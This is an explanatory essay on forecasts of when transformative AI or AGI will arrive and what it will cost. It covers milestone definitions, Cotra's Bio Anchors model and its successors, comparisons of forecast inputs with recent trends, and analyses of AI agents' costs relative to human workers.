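# When transformative AI will arrive and what it will cost: how the two expectations shape strategy, and why forecasters disagree

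## What do a timeline and a cost measure?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Governments, companies and researchers preparing for very powerful AI use timelines to decide what to fund now and what can wait. They also need to estimate what such AI will cost, because a system can exist for years before more than a few buyers can afford it. The two estimates are hard to separate because many definitions of the milestone include a price.

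### The milestones

The broadest of the common milestones is transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people who encountered the term thought it meant something much smaller. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

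Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which requires only one of three things. AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of world wages, at about what it costs to employ people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

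Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match or beat skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Exact definitions vary, and the differences matter later in this section. Transformative AI need not be AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, but is poor at much else. AGI could also fail to be transformative, at least for a time, if it cost far more than the people who now do the same work.

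### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2060. The median is 2035, because the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2060, with 10% of the probability before it and 10% after it, including the chance that the milestone never arrives. The interval is lopsided, extending six years before the median and 25 years after it.

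A second forecaster might put the same three points at 2033, 2035 and 2038. The two forecasters have the same median, but the first gives a one in ten chance that transformative AI arrives by 2029, and the second gives a much lower chance. Quoting only the medians would hide this difference, which matters to a government deciding whether it needs an emergency plan by 2030.

How to interpret a survey's timeline depends on how it was built. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. This kind of curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a chance that the forecast event never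 happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks about AGI timelines in two parts. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happens. If a panellist answers 80% to the first part, their median year in the second part is the year by which the overall probability reaches 40%, so it is earlier than their ordinary median, when the overall probability reaches 50%. The institute also publishes the 25% and 75% points. These mark a 50% interval, which is narrower than an 80% interval and so looks more confident even when the underlying opinion is the same.

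### Two dates and two costs

The arrival date is when a system can first do the work, at any price. The affordability date is when that work is available at a stated price, such as the wage of the person who does it today, and it is undefined without one. Adoption is a further step, since a hospital may leave a cheap and capable system unused for years because of the law, habit or distrust. Grace and colleagues tried to exclude adoption from their survey by telling respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

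Cost also comes in two kinds. Training cost is the one-off cost of producing a model. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as trial and error on a massive scale, which costs more the larger the model is and the more computation each try at the task takes. Running cost, or inference cost, recurs with every task the finished model performs. For a model that costs $1 billion to train and $10 per task to run, training adds $1,000 per task over a million tasks and $1 per task over a billion.

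Training cost mostly affects when a system arrives, because nobody has the system until some developer can pay to train it. Even "at any price" is therefore limited to the largest sum a developer can raise. Running cost mostly affects how affordable the system is, at least if it has many users.

The cost ratio is the running cost of an AI completing a task, divided by the cost of paying a person to do it. If the AI costs $8 and the person costs $40, the ratio is 0.2, and anything below 1 means the AI is cheaper. The running cost includes failed attempts, so an agent that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs about $8 per completed task, assuming that a failed task is worth retrying and that checking the result is free.

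### Units of computation and of ability

Forecasters count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Ten thousand of these chips running continuously for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

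Effective compute adjusts raw FLOP for better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. It is the training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year, which has to be given with the number. For example, if a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need only a quarter of the computation that 2023 methods would have needed, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms.

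The most widely used unit of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them, though for some tasks it uses estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

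A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is misread as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and the chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

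The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the next tenfold jump, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

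METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. None of these time horizons includes a price, so an agent with a one-week horizon may cost a tenth of the person's wage for that week or ten times that wage.

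### Definitions with a price in them

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and its running cost must be "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor". A footnote in the same Forecasting Research Institute post omits the cost limit and describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

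The AI Impacts survey sets a stricter cost condition. Grace and colleagues told respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on an earlier round of the survey, explains that cost is included because the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. But the survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, count as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to, with no comparison to a human wage. Respondents were therefore forecasting roughly when AI could first do each narrower task, but for high-level machine intelligence they were forecasting roughly when it would also be cheaper than human workers.

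A third version comes from an essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". It also requires that the AI be quick and affordable to train, a condition that neither LEAP nor AI Impacts mentions.

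In one entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) separated "transformative AGI", which meets the contest's terms, from a superhuman but expensive AGI, which does not. They set the cost limit at under $25 an hour and gave that step the lowest probability in their argument. They also took the contest to require deployment at scale, although Schukraft and Favaloro wrote only "developed". They reasoned that price is irrelevant to some dangers from AI, which need just one extraordinary feat, such as the design of a weapon. Other dangers come from AI doing ordinary work in bulk, and these depend on price and scale. This is a fair reading of why a funder worried about catastrophe might care about wages, but it also means that an entry could give a tiny probability to the contest's AGI and still expect a dangerous system much sooner.

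Other definitions specify only what the AI can do. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), run in 2012 and 2013, also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses "human-level machine intelligence" for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The abbreviation HLMI therefore covers three different milestones, and only AI Impacts' includes a price. METR has used AGI for AI that automates the great bulk of non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complex projects that last months.

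### One system over three years

Suppose a system does legal work as well as an excellent lawyer who costs $100 an hour. For the same work, the system costs $10,000 in year 0, $500 in year 1 and $50 in year 2, so the ratio of its cost to the lawyer's is 100, then 5, then 0.5. The definitions above all require breadth, so suppose the system also does every other job equally well, including physical ones, at the same ratios. Suppose too that it is on sale from year 0 and was cheap to train.

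| Definition | Highest cost ratio allowed | First year the system qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | no limit | 0 |
| Human-level machine intelligence, AI Futures Project | no limit | 0 |
| AGI, METR | no limit | 0, if "automates" means "can automate" |
| AGI, LEAP | 5 | 1 |
| AGI, Open Philanthropy contest | about 1 | 2 |
| High-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts | just under 1 | 2 |

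The system's abilities never change over the three years. Forecasters who knew its whole history in advance would still give three different dates for it, and all three would be right. In year 1 it barely passes LEAP's test, because "no more than" five times includes exactly five. It would fail at $501 an hour.

Transformative AI is harder to date. Under Karnofsky's jobs criterion, the system must cost about as much as people do, so year 2 clearly qualifies and year 1 is debatable. His science criterion has no cost requirement, so a system that can replace scientists could count from year 0 if its research eventually leads to a technology that transforms the world, though nobody could confirm that until much later.

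The form of the cost limit also matters. All the limits in the table are ratios to human pay, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a flat hourly rate. At $50 an hour in year 2, the system does legal work for half of what the lawyer charges but costs twice their limit of $25 an hour.

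## How do forecasters turn a price into an arrival date?

Forecasters who expect developers to train transformative AI much as they train today's models can predict its arrival partly from the cost of training. They estimate how much computation the training would take, then work out when a developer will first be able to pay for it. They use that date as the arrival date, regardless of what the finished model would cost to run.

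Early forecasts of this kind were based only on the price of a computer as powerful as the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both expected AGI in the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought these forecasts left out a large cost. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that someone who owned a computer as powerful as a brain would still have to find the right program to run on it. In modern AI, developers search for that program by training a model. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra released a report of more than 200 pages that tries to estimate that cost. Most people call it "Bio Anchors".

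### The affordability condition

A developer can afford the training run in year t if

S(t) × P(t) ≥ R(t)

where S(t) is the most the developer can spend, in dollars, P(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and R(t) is the number of FLOP that training requires. Budgets and FLOP per dollar tend to rise over time, while better algorithms lower the requirement.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that training requires 10^30 FLOP, a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP and the largest budget is $1 billion. The budget then buys 10^27 FLOP, a thousandth of the requirement. Closing a 1,000-fold gap takes about ten doublings. If the requirement halves and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, each contributes 0.4 doublings a year. Budgets that double every two years contribute another 0.5. The total is 1.3 doublings a year, so the gap closes in about 7.7 years.

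If the requirement were ten times larger, the wait would grow by only about 2.6 years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. So the method can give a usable date from a very rough estimate of the requirement. The date is more sensitive to growth rates. If the three trends together produced 0.65 doublings a year instead of 1.3, the wait would double to more than 15 years.

### How much computation would training take?

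Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She then asked what it would cost to train a single model that could have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

Her evidence was the human brain, which shows that a physical system of a certain size can do the work. She told Filan that her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is about 10^15 FLOP per second. It assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten FLOP each time. The brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so computation inside neurons adds little to the total unless each neuron does over a thousand times as much as a synapse.

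Cotra's median guess was that a transformative model would have to be ten times this size. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the figure, but engineers usually do worse than evolution, which raises it. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and captures less detail.

The brain's size determines how much computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person takes in during one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. The computation needed for training also depends on how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs, for which Cotra used several hypotheses that she called anchors. The research group Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the following medians and weights.

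| Anchor | What the training computation should match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
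| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

"Horizon" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence gets feedback after one sentence, while a model learning to run research projects might wait months. Even the short-horizon anchor implies roughly 300 million years of experience, because 10^32 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is 10^16 subjective seconds.

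The other anchors also involve considerable judgment. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP a second for 32 years performs about 10^24 in total, and Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher. She adjusted it upward partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and partly because a much lower figure would have made it quite likely that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, was already enough for transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any one time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

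According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found the treatment of horizons the most contentious part. The right horizon depends largely on whether hard tasks break down into easy ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating the step, without being trained on millions of whole essays. If research works the same way, the short-horizon anchor is closer to the truth. If not, the model may need to train on tasks that each take days, weeks or months. For a model ten times the size of a brain, that would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021.

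### The three trends and the median

Cotra's full range of requirements covers about 22 orders of magnitude. To turn it into dates, she projected the three trends in the affordability condition from 2025 onward:

- **Algorithms.** The required computation halves every two to three years or so, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- **Hardware price.** The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
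- **Willingness to spend.** The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years, more slowly later on, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra based this ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

For each year, the model finds the largest affordable run and adds up the probabilities of all the requirements that run would satisfy. Epoch AI reports the resulting probability of arrival as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 10% point is 2031, the median is 2052 and the 90% point is after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid making it look too precise.

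She put most of her effort into the requirement, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* fairly criticizes her for putting relatively little into the trends. The example above shows why this was risky.

### The brain as a yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in early 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and argued that the stranger anchors hardly matter, because the very high and very low ones cancel out. He argued that a forecaster who kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same date.

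This answers the complaint about evolution and worms, but not the suspicion that the brain is irrelevant. Other critics think the brain does far more computation than a count of synapses suggests. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. Even if he was wrong by a factor of 100, the date would move by only about five years at the rates in the example.

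Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI dropped the brain altogether. Their Direct Approach, published in 2023, takes the requirement from a scaling law, a formula fitted to data on how a model's errors shrink as it grows. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from real training runs. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. L − E therefore measures how much evidence each token provides, on average, to an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model's writing from a person's, so the judge needs more text as the difference shrinks.

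Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that if a model's work is indistinguishable from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, the model can probably do science. Epoch polled its staff on how much text a human judge should need to tell the model's work from the expert's, and got an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The staff also guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. Together these numbers determine how small L − E has to be, and the scaling law then gives the computation needed to make it that small.

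Epoch treats the result as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists this well. The scaling law also came from models trained on internet text. And the estimate relies on a poll of staff intuitions about judges, where Cotra's relied on intuition about horizons, so I would not call this requirement much firmer than hers.

The rest of the calculation follows Cotra's. The model runs many simulations with different inputs, and the probability for a given year is the share of simulations in which the affordability condition holds. Hadshar reports a median of 2036 with the original inputs. After Epoch raised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress in October 2023, the median on its page was 2029.

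### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Both of these models assume the trends continue at a rate that doesn't depend on how good AI has become. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, removes this assumption. It starts from a Bio Anchors requirement and divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, the share of these tasks that AI performs rises from 20% to 100%. The added research effort improves algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute again.

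With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of about 2040. The AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that computation and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the loop to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, these produce effective compute, and effective compute automates work. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model therefore calculates spending, which Cotra had to guess. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time, subject to limits such as the cost of expanding chip production quickly. At its median settings, GATE gives an arrival date of 2034.

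GATE's planner normally has perfect foresight, which real investors lack. Epoch offers an optional setting in which investors are unsure how much computation automation requires, and expects this uncertainty to slow investment. GATE also leaves out data shortages and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number. It is more useful for seeing how the parts interact than for the arrival date it produces.

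The AI Futures Project has since moved away from the brain too, and sets its requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

### What if computation is not enough?

All these models assume that a developer who can pay for the computation will get the AI. Cotra told Filan that the date could be later, because developers might lack the data or the training environments, or earlier, if a group of specialised systems transformed the economy before anyone could afford to train one general model. Epoch AI adds that the report ignores outside events that could hold AI back. Cotra thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

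Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of these criticisms. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI in one giant run of trial and error. He expected narrower systems to spread through the economy first, generating money and data that would make later systems broader. But he thought the method could still show which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford almost any training run there is reason to think necessary by 2060. They would also have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles.

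Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He thought any estimate between 25% and 75% was defensible for 2060, and had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50% for 2036.

The 50% limit for 2036 now looks too low. By early 2026, Astral Codex Ten described 2030 as matching the prevailing mood, and a median of 2030 implies a chance above 50% by 2036. Such limits depend on the same trends as the median. If computation becomes affordable faster than Cotra projected, the abundance that Karnofsky expected in 2060 comes much sooner.

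### The inputs against the record

A second group of forecasters estimated the same trends, which provides a good test of them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, and the median arrival date moved to about 2090.

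The superforecasters started from a much lower estimate of training compute than Cotra did. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million and a dollar to buy 7 × 10^17 FLOP. Cotra's figures for 2025 were $1 billion and, after a revision in 2022, 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the superforecasters and 3.8 × 10^27 for Cotra, a difference of about 150 times. Some of the difference arises because they were estimating different things. For instance, the tournament asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

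The growth rates also differed. In the table below, the recent rates for price and spending come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The recent rate for algorithms comes from the Epoch data that Alexander used.

| Years needed for | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | about 0.6 |
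| FLOP required to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | about 0.6 |

Spending affected the output most. Hadshar collected the superforecasters' reasons for expecting so little of it, which were reasonable at the time. Training costs seemed to have been stuck around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and training text looked scarce. One team suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon be more sensible about spending.

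The cost of the largest training run passed the superforecasters' $35 million forecast more than a year early. Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at $61 million, using a tentative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate $61 million in 2023 becomes about $750 million in 2025. This extrapolated cost is much closer to Cotra's $1 billion than to the superforecasters' figure.

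Cotra's numbers were also too high for training compute. The first model that Epoch AI estimates used over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Unless it was far over that threshold, it used much less than the 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP that her inputs imply for that year. Unreleased runs may have been larger.

Cotra's worst error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. At 10.7-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gap in the earlier example closes in 2.9 years instead of 7.7. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, it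 gave a date of 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. The adjustment explains only part of the error, because halving every 16 months is a gain of about 70% a year, far below 200%. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and classifying images as well as AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that this was the part of the model she had thought about least.

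The recent rates may not last. Cotra's and the superforecasters' figures are averages over decades, and the record covers only a few years. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from $61 million in 2023, it would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP, roughly $300 billion, around 2030. Chip supply is another constraint. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year.

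Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The plans listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. These sums pay for buildings and equipment that last for years and also serve customers, so they are not training costs. But they make it hard to argue, as some of the tournament's forecasters did, that companies would lose interest in spending on AI.

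### Cotra's revised dates

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of its arrival at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that less capable AI could be transformative and that training with short horizons might be enough, and progress had been surprisingly fast.

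Hadshar records that she corrected her hardware prices at the same time. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were achieving about half of a chip's theoretical speed, up from a third. Together, these changes mean a dollar buys nearly ten times as much computation. In the earlier example, that would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

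In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of that year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts across the board. In her 2020 report, she had put only about 8% on transformative AI before 2030, though that is a different milestone, so the numbers are not directly comparable. In February 2026, she wrote in the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

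## Do frontier AI agents cost less than the people who would do the work?

Frontier AI agents usually cost less than people, at least on the software tasks METR has measured. When an agent succeeds at one of these tasks, it typically costs about 3% of what a person would. But that estimate leaves out the cost of having people check the work, and agents become much more expensive near the limit of their ability.

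Forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do a week's or a year's work, but this trend doesn't account for cost. If developers are getting longer horizons by spending more and more for each hour of human work the AI replaces, the delay between when AI can do the work and when it is affordable will keep growing.

### Cost per hour of human work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If an agent's horizon is two hours and a task of that length costs $30 to run, its hourly cost is $15. If horizons and costs per task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with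 people even as they become more capable.

Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots the horizon each model reaches against the amount it may spend. He couldn't just divide METR's spending by the horizon, because METR wants to know the best each model can do and so lets agents keep working until extra spending stops helping, and sometimes long after that. The human line on the chart is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

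Ord marked two points on each curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot". Before that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and after it, by less than 1%. At the saturation point, it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%, a threshold Ord acknowledged is somewhat arbitrary.

At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), while a human software engineer cost about $120. The agents were much more expensive near the limit of the task lengths they could handle. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, which o3 would fail half the time, it cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

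Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that capabilities may become affordable well after the dates projected from the METR trend, because models could be "impractically expensive when they first reach those capabilities".

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in this analysis. It covered few models, and he did not plot cost against release date or calculate how strong the correlation was. The most expensive models were OpenAI's, and METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model. Ord suspected that their true costs were several times lower. Epoch AI adds that he compared only models that were state of the art at release, so he missed how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

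### What a successful run costs

A 2026 reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. It divides the cost of a successful run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. This ratio leaves out failed attempts, which the cost ratio used so far includes.

For each model, the reply uses the successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The median ratio for the frontier models of early 2026 was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Longer tasks had lower ratios than shorter ones, probably because agents succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

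The reply also estimates an affordable horizon, which is the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending cap. It calculates this chance by multiplying the values of two fitted curves, one for the chance that the agent passes and one for the chance that a passing run stays under the cap. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. Under the tightest cap, about 3% of the human cost, the horizon was shorter at any given time but grew almost as fast as with no cap.

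### Two prices for GPT-5

When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks that take a person one to two hours, its median cost was $1.29 per task. A person paid $120 an hour would have cost $120 to $240, so GPT-5 cost about 1% as much. Under Ord's method, reaching a horizon of one to two hours takes a budget of more than $10 per task.

The budget has to be so large because METR's chart applies one spending limit to every task and counts unfinished runs as failures. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so success on some very long tasks raises the horizon even when the horizon is only an hour or two. Above $10 a task, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method divides a spending limit high enough for those tasks by the much shorter horizon, in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

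According to the reply, this makes hourly costs look 9 to 64 times higher than those of the median successful run, depending on the model. An error that varies so much between models could easily create or hide a trend, so it weakens Ord's evidence that hourly costs are rising as well as his estimates of how high they are.

Different prices and newer data also explain some of the disagreement. Ord estimates that GPT-5 costs $120 an hour, or $240 for a two-hour task. A simplified version of his method, using METR's updated data and market prices, gives $5 to $59 an hour across the models in the reply. These figures are all less than half the human rate, so even readers who prefer Ord's method have reason to doubt that these agents cost nearly as much as people.

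His method is still useful for a customer who needs an agent to do the hardest tasks it can manage. That customer can't know in advance which runs will succeed cheaply, so they have to approve a large budget for each one. But most runs will use much less than the budget, so the budget is a poor estimate of what an ordinary task costs.

### Larger tasks or more spending per hour of work?

An agent's cost per task can rise because it takes on longer tasks or because it uses more computation for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second makes it more expensive relative to a person. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person charges $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $4. If later models do longer tasks at the same rate, the agent will still cost 4% as much as the person. But if developers get agents to do longer tasks by letting them use far more computation, each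 doubling of task length might multiply the cost by eight. An eight-hour task would then cost $2,048, compared with $800 for the person.

| Task length | Cost of a person | Agent at the same rate | Agent that needs eight times the money per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $4 (4%) | $4 (4%) |
| 2 hours | $200 | $8 (4%) | $32 (16%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $16 (4%) | $256 (64%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $32 (4%) | $2,048 (256%) |

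The cost per task rises in both cases. An agent that keeps the same rate costs more per task only because it does more work, and cost never prevents the next doubling. The other agent loses its price advantage within three doublings, and by then a person is much cheaper.

Ord feared that much of METR's trend came from rising spending. The affordable horizon is the best evidence against this, because such growth would have stalled under a tight spending cap. It also avoids the main weakness of the 3% figure, since an agent that succeeds only on a few cheap tasks would not have a 50% chance of passing.

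### Failures, prices and human checking

The 3% figure could be too low because it counts only successful runs. At the 80% horizon, where agents complete most tasks, the ratio of agent cost to human cost stayed well below 1, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive than other models. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but made little difference for most other models.

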